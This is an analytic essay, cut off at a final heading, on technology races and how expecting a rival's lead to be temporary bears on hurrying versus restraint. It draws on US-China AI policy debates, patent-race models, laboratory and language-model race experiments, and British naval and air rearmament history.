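# Technology races and the belief that a rival's lead is temporary

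## What a temporary lead is and how it enters the choice to hurry

A technology race is a competition in which rival companies, research teams or states each try to be the first to develop a powerful technology. The EA Forum's *Technology race*, a short reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists weapons of mass destruction, spaceflight and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as examples. It adds that many people call any such contest an arms race, though the term can also refer only to races for military technology. Each competitor has to choose how fast to go, and going faster usually has drawbacks, such as fewer tests, more wasted money or a frightened rival. Whether the extra speed is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how long the leader is expected to stay ahead.

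People have used the forecast that a lead will not last to argue both for hurrying and for patience. Both arguments appeared within one week of May 2026, about the AI contest between the United States and China. In the policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argued for urgency. It put American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once, but that the opportunity might soon pass. Five days later, in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), also treated any lead as temporary but argued for patience. They argued that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that being ahead for a while earns only minimal rewards, too small to justify the accidents and international tension that rushing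 would bring. Both texts reject the image of a finish line. Anthropic recommended haste in policy, chiefly tighter controls on chip exports, and warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures.

The side that is behind faces the same puzzle. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a September 2026 opinion column in The Brussels Times, attributed China's refusal to slow down to its prospects. China seems to be closing the gap and adds electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a joint slowdown would limit China just as those advantages start to count. That is a reason to keep going, but a country that will draw level anyway also gains little by taking extra risks to get there a few months sooner. Somebody in Beijing could use the column's forecast to recommend caution.

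### The terms

The *leader* is the side ahead at a given moment, and the *follower* is the side behind. The two can swap roles during a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether states might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), calls these roles the Frontrunner and the Laggard.

The *gap* is the leader's advantage over the follower, measured either in capability or in the time the follower needs to match it. A six-month gap means a small difference in capability when a field moves slowly and a large one when it moves fast. The size of the gap also depends on what is being compared. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), a commentator on education and AI, asks people who speak of leading in AI: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a piece for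 the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) gives the United States a lead of a few months in AI research and development but a multiyear lead in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China.

*Hurried development* means going faster by accepting more risk of accident, waste or war. A laboratory hurries in this sense if it drops a month of safety tests, but not if it speeds up by discovering a cheaper training method. Governments sometimes accept this trade-off openly. Arbel and Tokson cite Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not fully match its users'. Falling behind seems to make the trade-off more tempting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' positions in a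 laboratory race game affected how often they chose the unsafe option, although this result came from exploratory analysis after both pre-registered hypotheses had failed.

*Restraint* is the opposite choice, going slower than one could for the sake of safety, cost or peace. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses the term "capability restraint" for the AI case. For example, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Pacing* is a narrower kind of restraint. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes it as companies slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or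 technical progress. Holding back a finished model from the public for longer tests would not count, because capabilities inside the laboratory would keep growing.

*Lock-in* means turning a lead into a lasting advantage before the lead ends. When Anthropic writes of locking in a 12 to 24 month lead, however, it means securing the lead itself. A secure two-year lead may give its holder time to achieve something permanent, or it may simply run out. Arbel and Tokson set a very high bar for permanence in a military race: the winner would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation so credibly that it submitted for good. A softer form of lock-in might be setting technical standards that everyone else then has to accept. The possibility of lock-in matters even to people who doubt it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)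 treats whether a winner could gain a decisive advantage as a key issue, because worry about the answer could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

A *shared danger*, finally, is a disaster that harms every side, whichever side causes it. Nuclear war is one, and loss of control over a very capable AI system would be another. If a prototype fails and ruins only its builder, that is an ordinary accident, which the builder already has good reason to guard against. With a shared danger, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in how fast the builder worked.

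### Three questions behind the word "temporary"

Whether a lead is temporary depends partly on its length. Arbel and Tokson give one example of a very short lead and two of very long ones. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. In stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on computer chips, leaders have stayed ahead for decades. All of these leads may end some day, but only the one in reasoning models was short enough for a follower to disregard.

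But a length in months is a forecast that holds only if the follower behaves as assumed. Some leads end even if the follower keeps working at its ordinary pace, because methods become public, components get cheaper, or the leader runs into a technical limit. For example, Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Other leads end only if the follower hurries. Where an advantage rests on factories, huge investment and know-how that nobody has written down, as Arbel and Tokson say of lithography and stealth, a follower at its normal pace may stay behind for a generation. An optimist who calls such a lead temporary is assuming that the follower will make an exceptional effort.

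In AI, the leader's own work helps shorten its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this *drafting*, a term from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. A follower drafts by copying the leader's work, buying the same inputs later at a lower price, or using methods the leader has already proven. One way of copying is distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about 6 to 7 months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If these rough numbers are close to right, drafting removes about half of the lead that the US would otherwise have. A slower leader would leave the follower with less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason for American restraint, because Chinese companies would have weaker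 models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company at the front accelerates the rest of the field.

Theft can end a lead more abruptly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can eliminate much or all of it overnight by copying secrets or stealing model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A follower that expects to succeed at this has little reason to take risks in its own laboratories, since when it catches up depends on how well the leader protects its secrets and weights.

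The importance of a lead also depends on what the leader can do while it lasts. A five-year lead in a product that confers no power over anyone is a commercial nuisance for the follower, but a three-month lead could be grave if it gave the leader time to do something irreversible. Anthropic argues that short leads in AI have military uses, because a government could field a new capability in weeks, and gives its own Claude Mythos Preview as an example. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model of that level first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. Anthropic also expects leads to compound, because more computing power allows more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and AI systems then take over more of the work of building their successors.

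Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would compound. They argue that a self-improving system would give its owner a durable advantage only if growth were exponential, whereas technologies usually meet diminishing returns and AI's final limits are likely to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. If so, a follower catches up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves. Much of their dispute with Anthropic concerns different layers of the same technology. Arbel and Tokson have the better evidence on ideas and algorithms, which leak. Chips and the machines that make them spread much more slowly, as their own lithography example shows, and Anthropic rests its hope of a lasting lead on chips. Neither side establishes how much a lead in chips is worth once the algorithms have spread.

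A leader can also use its lead in a way that benefits the follower. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The size of the lead limits how much time the leader can use this way. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because Chinese projects that do not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. A follower who expected the leader to use its lead for alignment work would fear the lead less than one who expected lock-in, even if both expected it to last equally long.

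### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how the answers combine. Its numbers are invented for convenience and are not estimates for any real race.

A follower draws level with the leader after L months if it does not hurry and after M months if it does, where M is smaller than L. Each month behind does it harm h, through lost sales, lost influence or weaker defences. The leader might also achieve lock-in, which would do the follower further harm K. If we assume that this risk runs at a constant monthly rate k while the lead lasts, the chance that lock-in has happened after t months is 1 − e^(−kt).

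Without hurrying, the follower's expected cost is

hL + K(1 − e^(−kL)).

With hurrying, M replaces L, and the follower also bears the expected cost of the accidents that haste brings. Subtracting one from the other gives what hurrying gains before accidents:

h(L − M) + K(e^(−kM) − e^(−kL)).

The follower should hurry if this gain is larger than the expected cost of accidents.

Let h = 1 and K = 100, so that lock-in is as bad as a hundred months of being behind. Let k = 0.01, roughly a one per cent chance of lock-in each month. Suppose haste adds ten percentage points to the follower's chance of an accident as bad as lock-in, so that the expected harm from the added risk is 10.

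| L (months without hurrying) | M (months with hurrying) | Gain from fewer months behind | Gain from lower lock-in risk | Total gain | Worth an accident cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | about 2 | No |
| 24 | 6 | 18 | 15.5 | about 33.5 | Yes |
| 60 | 58 | 2 | 1.1 | about 3 | No |

Hurrying is worthwhile only in the 24-month case. There it shortens the time spent behind by 18 months, a benefit of 18. It also lowers the chance of lock-in from about 21.3 per cent to about 5.8 per cent, and this reduction of 15.5 percentage points is a benefit of 15.5 if lock-in counts as a loss of 100.

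The follower facing a 60-month lead is by far the worst off. Its expected loss without hurrying is about 105, compared with 45 for the 24-month lead and 12 for the 6-month lead. Yet hurrying would reduce that loss by only about 3, because it would shorten the lead by only two months. A frightened government can easily confuse how bad it is to be behind with how much hurrying would help. Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends mainly on how much it shortens the lead. With these numbers, it has to save about 5 months when the lead is 6 months long, about 5.5 months when it is 24 and about 6.4 months when it is 60. The threshold changes little while the lead grows tenfold. A short lead is different mainly because it leaves so little time to save. For hurrying to be worthwhile, the follower facing a 6-month lead would have to catch up within about a month.

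This helps explain how the two speakers at the outset can both truthfully call the rival's lead temporary yet give opposite advice. The one who says that the lead will end anyway is claiming that M is close to L, which favors patience whether the lead has six months left or sixty. The one who says that it will end if we make the effort is claiming that M is far below L. For example, if a lead would otherwise last twenty years and an exceptional effort could end it in two, hurrying gains about 286, which far outweighs an accident cost of 10.

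Fear of lock-in does not automatically favour haste either. If the monthly rate k is ten times higher, at 0.1, the gain in the 24-month case rises from 33.5 to about 64. In the 6-month case it rises from 2 to about 7, which is still too little. In the 60-month case it falls from about 3 to about 2, because the leader will almost certainly have locked in its advantage before month 58, and arriving then instead of in month 60 does not protect the follower. Haste protects against lock-in only if it lets the follower catch up while lock-in is still uncertain.

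The severity of an accident deserves as much attention as the lead. If the ten extra percentage points of risk concern a disaster ten times as bad as lock-in, the expected harm is 100, and even the 24-month case no longer supports hurrying. In that case, the follower could accept the added risk only if the disaster were at most a little over three times as bad as lock-in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes hypothetical officials who accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. Their gamble makes sense only if they consider defeat nearly as bad as the disaster, or if they think haste would greatly improve their chance of avoiding defeat.

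This calculation assumes that the leader does not react when the follower speeds up. A real leader may speed up too, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that racing can cause an opponent to race when it otherwise would not have. If the leader's response pushed M from 6 months back to 20 in the 24-month case, the gain would drop from 33.5 to about 7, less than the loss from accidents. The leader may also have a *preventive motive*, a reason to act now because it expects to be weaker later. Formal race models include such reactions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, a company has more incentive to break away from pacing when rivals must wait longer to observe its internal progress.

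The follower here also knows L and M, which nobody does in practice. If it believes that haste will end a 24-month lead in 6 months, but haste would actually take 22, it accepts an accident loss of 10 for a gain of less than 4. It can also make the opposite mistake and wait for a lead to end when only effort would have ended it.

This calculation includes only the follower's own losses. Suppose the accidents also do 30 units of expected damage to everyone else, on top of the follower's 10. In the 24-month case, hurrying then does 40 units of expected damage in total and brings the follower a gain of 33.5. A follower that considers only its own gains and losses will still hurry.

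## When a follower gives up, keeps pace or speeds up

How much a follower gains by hurrying depends on how the leader responds. Economists have studied this since the late 1970s with models of patent races, in which rival firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In many of these models, a follower works less as it falls further behind, and it may quit even when the gap is very small. This fits poorly with the common fear that being behind makes competitors reckless. In laboratory experiments, people who fell behind have not reliably slowed down or become reckless.

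### Why a tiny lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms that do research at the same fixed pace. Research costs c per unit of time, and the prize is worth V. A firm's chance of making the discovery in the next moment, μ, grows with the total time it has spent on the problem. At each moment the firm therefore expects to earn μV − c, which is negative for a beginner and becomes positive later. The prize is large enough to repay one firm working alone, but too small to repay two firms that both work until one succeeds.

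Suppose one firm starts a day earlier. The other can still win by luck, but it can never overtake the first in experience while both keep working. Its decision follows from reasoning backwards:

1. At some point the leader has enough experience to break even although the follower stays to the end. From then on, nothing can drive the leader out.
2. The follower has a day's less experience, so at that point it still expects a loss, and it quits.
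3. Both firms can foresee this. The leader has no reason to leave earlier, and the follower would on average lose money on any research it did before quitting. It never starts.

A head start of any length, even an hour, is enough to make the follower quit. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower may quit even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite. If the prize were large enough for both firms to expect a profit from racing to the end, both would stay in whatever the gap.

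The argument also assumes that firms cannot commit in advance to staying in the race. If the follower could commit to continuing whatever happened, the leader would leave instead. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such commitments as empty threats, since a firm would abandon them once they became unprofitable. A government that has staked its prestige on a programme may be more firmly committed than a firm, and so harder to discourage.

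### How a follower can get in front

Preemption is no longer automatic once the follower can leapfrog the leader. One way this can happen is through luck in a project with several stages. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the patentable product. A less experienced follower may happen to make this invention first. Everyone learns of it at once, and the former leader may then be the one to quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower never enters, works for a limited time and then leaves, or stays in for good.

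An early breakthrough is worth more to the follower than a late one. Suppose a firm in the second stage makes the final discovery at a rate θ, pays c per unit of time and discounts the future at a rate r. If it is alone there, its expected profit is (θV − c)/(r + θ). If its rival reaches the second stage too, each firm expects (θV − c)/(r + 2θ), which is roughly half as much when r is small. A leader that is overtaken early has little experience and quits. If it is overtaken later, it carries on because it is likely to finish the first stage soon.

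The other way to leapfrog is secrecy. If the leader learns of the follower's work only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader reacts. A short race with invented numbers shows how this delay affects effort, using the third model in the same paper.

In each period a firm can stand still at no cost, walk one step for 10, or run two steps for 40. The prize is 100. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, a coin toss decides the winner. Each firm sees its rival's move only after the period is over. The leader has one step left.

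| Gap | Follower's move | Follower's average steps | Leader's move | Leader's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (level) | runs | 2 | runs | 2 |
| Medium (1 step) | runs 60% of the time, otherwise quits | 1.2 | walks 80% of the time, otherwise runs | 1.2 |
| Large (2 steps or more) | quits | 0 | walks | 1 |

When the firms are level, both run, and each pays 40 for an even chance of winning 100. Neither walks to save money, because it would then be certain to lose.

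With a gap of one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. If the follower always quit, the leader would walk, and the follower could then draw level by running. If the follower always ran, the leader would run too, and the follower would lose the 40 it spent. At the percentages in the table, neither firm can do better by changing its move. The follower breaks even by running, because it spends 40 for an 80 per cent chance of a tie worth 50. The leader earns 60 for certain if it runs and expects the same if it walks (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 − 10).

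A follower two steps behind cannot win here, since the leader needs only one more step. It would also quit in a longer race. One run against a walking leader would cut the gap to one step, but a follower one step behind only breaks even on average, so it would never recover the cost of that run.

A larger prize can make the follower quit more often. If the prize rises to 150, the follower quits 60 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the leader runs about 47 per cent of the time instead of 20. The leader has more to lose from a tie, so it is willing to walk only if the follower quits more often. By Fudenberg and colleagues' own equations, a larger prize lowers the expected effort of a follower in this position, although they write that a larger reward raises it. A larger prize does make a follower that is one step behind willing to chase when it is further from the finish.

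The delay before firms see each other's progress matters more than the prize. If firms observe each other twice as often, the follower competes only when it is within half a step of the leader. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the follower competes only when the two are level, and the smallest lead again decides the race. A follower that can hide its work therefore has more reason to stay in the race than one whose progress is visible.

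### Effort that fades as the gap grows

Firms in the 1983 models have few choices about how hard to work. In 1985 Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race without luck in which firms choose their effort freely, and found that a follower with no prospect of winning gives up at once. When they added chance in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar result for a two-stage race, where both firms increase their research if the follower catches up.

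With chance involved, the follower thus reduces its effort gradually instead of suddenly dropping out. Economists call this loss of effort the discouragement effect. It arises because one more success is worth more to the leader than to the follower. A success brings the leader closer to a position where the follower hardly competes, so the leader can win cheaply. A success for the follower only brings it back to an even contest, in which both firms spend heavily. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version of the 1987 model that treats time and progress as continuous, also produces this effect in the cases its author could solve exactly.

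A patent race ends when somebody wins, but most firms keep competing after a discovery, and a follower can profit from catching up even if it never takes the lead. Philippe Aghion and co-authors put this kind of competition into a model of economic growth in 2001, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin*, a paper on races with a shared danger. In the growth model, innovation is step by step, so a follower must match the leader's technology before it can surpass it.

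Tougher competition affects firms differently depending on the gap between them. Level firms earn little while they undercut each other, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A follower has less reason to catch up, because drawing level now brings lower profits. In 2005 Aghion and other co-authors described the relation between competition and innovation as an inverted U. Innovation first rises with competition, as level firms try to escape it, then falls when the discouragement of followers outweighs that effect. A policy that makes competition fiercer may therefore speed up two rivals that are nearly level and slow down one that is far behind.

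In these models, a follower can catch up if progress comes partly in lucky jumps or if the leader learns too late how hard the follower is working. Catching up is also easier if the follower can use the leader's results, for example under the licences that Grossman and Shapiro consider. Several early models, including one that Glenn Loury published in 1979, assumed that past work does not improve a firm's present chances, so no firm in them could pull ahead. A lead is hardest to close when progress is steady, visible and cumulative, and the leader can match any burst of speed.

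In the patent races, however, a lead never ends on its own. The winner takes everything, and in the first 1983 model a firm that stops working cannot return, so waiting means losing. A follower in these models quits because it judges that speeding up would be unprofitable, not because it expects to catch up later. The models therefore explain discouragement well, but they do little to explain why a follower might wait patiently.

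### What people do in laboratory races

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 theory on people and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly. Level competitors invested more near the end, but this may have been part of a general, unexplained tendency to invest more as they made progress. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found in another laboratory race that average effort was highest when players were level. The prediction that close races are intense has therefore held up better than the prediction that followers become discouraged.

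Effort in a patent race costs only money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, published July 2026) added a choice between safety and speed. Pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, whichever option the rival chose. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

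The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

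The two preregistered predictions that failed both concerned risk. The researchers expected more Safe play when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected a participant's appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, about 64 per cent of the time.

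Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Such exploratory analysis can suggest explanations but gives weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A positive coefficient in the table means the factor was associated with more Unsafe play.

| Regression | Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | Player is further ahead |
|---|---|---|
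| Separate effects, first-round choice left out | 0.86 | 0.11 (not significant at 5%) |
| Separate effects, first-round choice included | 0.83 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Combined effects, first-round choice left out | 0.64 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Combined effects, first-round choice included | 0.61 | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered type of model | 0.28 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

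The opponent's last choice is the more reliable of the two factors. For a player who had just played Safe and was at an average distance from the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe as after the opponent had played Safe (a coefficient of about 0.6). Even this association was weaker in the preregistered type of model, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

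The evidence on position is much weaker, although the paper's title depends on it. Being ahead was associated with less Unsafe play only in the models with combined effects, and only one of those estimates barely passed the threshold. That estimate also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same regression gives a coefficient of about +0.17, so being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

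The rules of the game could also explain any recklessness among followers. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round, earn more each time and run no risk. Some followers may therefore have chosen Unsafe for the money, with no hope of catching up. A follower who chose Unsafe gained only half a step per round on the leader, and only while the leader chose Safe. A leader who also chose Unsafe could not be caught, much like the leader in the first 1983 model. Participants could not quit the race as a discouraged firm would.

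The risk was also private, because a setback cost only the winner money. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about how people behave when one side's accident would harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also did not measure how long participants expected a lead to last. A survey after the game instead asked whether they had expected the competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. It is therefore unclear from the data whether a follower who played Unsafe thought that the gap was about to close or that it would otherwise last to the end.

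### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a larger group, including both researchers from the human experiment, gave the game to AI language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. Most models also showed a narrow range of behaviour, whereas individual people differed widely.

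The models responded to the race in different ways. The researchers trained a statistical classifier on each group's choices and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. For people, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of that reliance and the gap for 14 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, with 51 per cent for the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano, the gap counted most, at 44 per cent, but the classifier did no better than chance at telling that model's rare Unsafe choices from its Safe ones.

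People also departed sharply from theory. Pham and colleagues reconstructed an evolutionary model from the human study, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Under the model's main settings, Unsafe play should fall from 98 per cent when the maximum risk is 60 per cent to about 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. The participants hardly changed their behaviour between those two levels.

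The language models may not have understood the game well. The researchers tested comprehension on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent of cases and the expected payoff in 17 per cent. The models' choices also depended on the prompt's wording. Describing a company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. These results are weak evidence of how an AI company or a government would act when behind.

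Further races with three to five players show why the effect of position is hard to measure. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who favour them tend to take the lead and then keep choosing them. The human data have the same problem, because each participant's position depended partly on their own earlier choices.

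## Waiting out a rival's lead: British warships in the 1850s and rearmament in the 1930s

Unlike a firm in a patent race, a country that is second to develop a new weapon can still end up with more of them, provided no war breaks out first. British governments relied on this twice. In the late 1850s they let France build the first seagoing ironclad, a warship protected by iron armour, and overtook France within a few years. In the 1930s they expected rearmament to close the gap with Germany, but the gap was still growing when war came.

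### Letting France build first

Britain had the world's largest navy in the 1850s, and nearly all of its warships were wooden. It would therefore lose more than France from an invention that made wooden ships obsolete. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for ship design as Surveyor of the Navy, argued in an 1858 memorandum that a country with so many ships should not introduce a new and expensive class of warship until a foreign power forced it to, but must then follow without delay. He believed that the moment had come, because France had begun to build fast frigates with thick metal plates on their sides.

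Walker thought the French lead would be temporary only if Britain hurried, and he was confident that British shipyards could hurry when they had to. They had done so after 1850, when France launched *Napoléon*, the first large battleship designed from the start for a screw propeller, and Britain responded by building screw battleships of its own. *Our Screw Steam Navy*, an article of the period, claimed that even French and American officers acknowledged British screw warships as far superior. That was too generous. By 1858 the Royal Navy had only a precarious edge over France in wooden steam battleships, and Britain's real advantage was its capacity to build more ships.

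The French navy began building the ironclad *Gloire* at Toulon in the spring of 1858. Its hull was wooden, partly because French industry could not yet produce iron hulls in large numbers, and was covered with iron plates about 12 centimetres thick. Britain responded more slowly than Walker's memorandum might suggest. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, called for designs only on 22 November 1858, and at first wanted a wooden-hulled ship of about *Gloire*'s size. Walker doubted that iron hulls would ever replace wooden ones. In January 1859 he suggested consulting private shipbuilders with experience in iron, in addition to the royal dockyards, and the Admiralty eventually chose an iron hull.

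Walker also wanted a ship that would outmatch *Gloire*, which made it almost certain that the French ship would be finished first. The Admiralty ordered *Warrior* from a private company, the Thames Ironworks, in May 1859. The ship cost about £377,000 and was more than 50 percent larger than *Gloire*.

| Ship | Hull | Begun | Launched | Ready for service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gloire* (France) | wood | spring 1858 | November 1859 | August 1860 |
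| *Couronne* (France) | iron | February 1859 | March 1861 | February 1862 |
| *Warrior* (Britain) | iron | May 1859 | December 1860 | October 1861 |

The building times of the two iron-hulled ships reflect Britain's greater industrial strength. France began *Couronne* three months before the Thames Ironworks began *Warrior* but finished it four months after *Warrior*, although *Couronne* was much smaller. Britain produced about four times as much pig iron as France in 1860, and its private yards had been building iron merchant ships for years.

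For about fourteen months, France had a seagoing ironclad in service and Britain had none. But one ship could do little against the rest of the British fleet, and more French ones were slow to arrive. On 31 May 1861 a speaker in the House of Commons read out a letter from the French economist Michel Chevalier. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Chevalier wrote that France had one ironclad fit for use and would soon have a second. Two more would take at least a year, and France would have six in two years. Chevalier wanted to calm British fears, so he had a motive to play down the danger, and his figure of six did not include ten further ironclads that France had ordered in November 1860. But Britain already had seven iron-hulled ironclads built or on order.

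Waiting also spared Britain some expensive experiments. As late as September 1860, a letter to The Times treated the material of future warships as a question the public still had to settle. Within a few years, navies moved from wooden hulls to wooden hulls cased in iron, and then to armoured iron hulls. Britain largely skipped the intermediate stage, although in 1861 the Admiralty converted some half-built wooden ships into ironclads to keep up with French numbers.

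British ministers also had information about the French navy while they waited. Chevalier pointed out that the French government published the state of its navy in an official report. A report to the Cabinet dated 6 January 1859, four months before ministers ordered *Warrior*, compared the English and French navies; the National Maritime Museum holds a copy. The public knew less than ministers did. According to Hansard, the government refused in March 1859 to give Parliament Walker's letters of the previous year, saying they were confidential.

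### From the Ten Year Rule to the race in the air

After the First World War, Britain again relied on having time to respond. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed forces to assume that the British Empire would not fight a major war for ten years. Ministers kept renewing this assumption, which became known as the Ten Year Rule, and in 1928 they made the renewal automatic. They abandoned it in March 1932, after Japan attacked China. By then, years of small orders had left Britain with much less capacity to make weapons. The governments of the 1930s first had to rebuild an arms industry, whereas Walker had counted on shipyards that were already busy.

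In November 1933, ten months after Hitler came to power, the British government set up the Defence Requirements Committee, a group of senior officials and service chiefs, to identify the worst weaknesses in Britain's defences. The committee treated Germany as the main long-term danger, although Japan was the more immediate one. Neville Chamberlain, then the finance minister, persuaded his colleagues to cut the army's share of the proposed spending and give more to the air force at home. Britain also had to consider Italy. The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* argues that war with any one of the three would surely have led the other two to move against British territories.

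In March 1935 Hitler told two visiting British ministers that his air force had already reached parity with Britain's. He was exaggerating, but the claim caused alarm, and in May the government announced a faster expansion of the Royal Air Force (RAF). British air intelligence was still fairly optimistic. Between 1933 and 1935 it forecast that German expansion would peak in 1937 and that Britain would catch up by 1939, according to *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022). On this forecast, Britain only had to continue its own programme, because Germany would stop expanding its air force.

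That hope faded from the autumn of 1936, as reports indicated that Germany would build the largest air force it could. British planners in effect gave up on parity. A proposal of October 1937 aimed to give the RAF, by the summer of 1941, about the front-line strength that Germany would have in late 1938. Even if everything went to plan, Britain would be almost three years behind an air force that was still growing.

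The government therefore looked for a cheaper aim. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for Coordination of Defence, argued that the RAF needed to prevent a "knockout blow", a bombing campaign that would defeat Britain before it could use its larger economic resources. Fighters could do this for less money, so the RAF did not need as many bombers as Germany. New technology, including the chain of radar stations Britain was building to detect approaching bombers, was not the main reason for official confidence. Pischedda, drawing on the historian Norman Gibbs, notes that radar and the new Hurricane and Spitfire fighters featured little in debates over air force plans between 1936 and 1939.

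The table gives the usual rounded post-war figures for aircraft output and the number of British squadrons with modern fighters, as listed in Winston Churchill's memoirs.

| Year | Aircraft built in Britain | Aircraft built in Germany | British squadrons with modern fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2,800 | 5,200 | 5 (September) |
| 1939 | 7,900 | 8,300 | 26 (summer) |
| 1940 | 15,000 | more than 10,000 | 47 (July) |

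Britain built almost as many aircraft as Germany in 1939 and more in 1940. Its cumulative total took longer to catch up, because Britain kept falling further behind until its rate of production matched Germany's. Over 1938 and 1939 together, Britain built about 10,700 aircraft and Germany about 13,500. Britain's total since the start of 1938 passed Germany's only during 1940. These totals include training aircraft and take no account of quality.

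Pischedda's calculations from military records also show the German lead growing. Between October 1938 and September 1939, the number of British military aircraft rose by 91 per cent, which would have looked like rapid improvement to a minister who considered only the RAF, but the number of German ones rose by 179 per cent. Among the types that mattered most in the later Battle of Britain, the number of German bombers and fighters rose by 235 per cent and the number of British fighters by 129 per cent.

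### The advice before Munich

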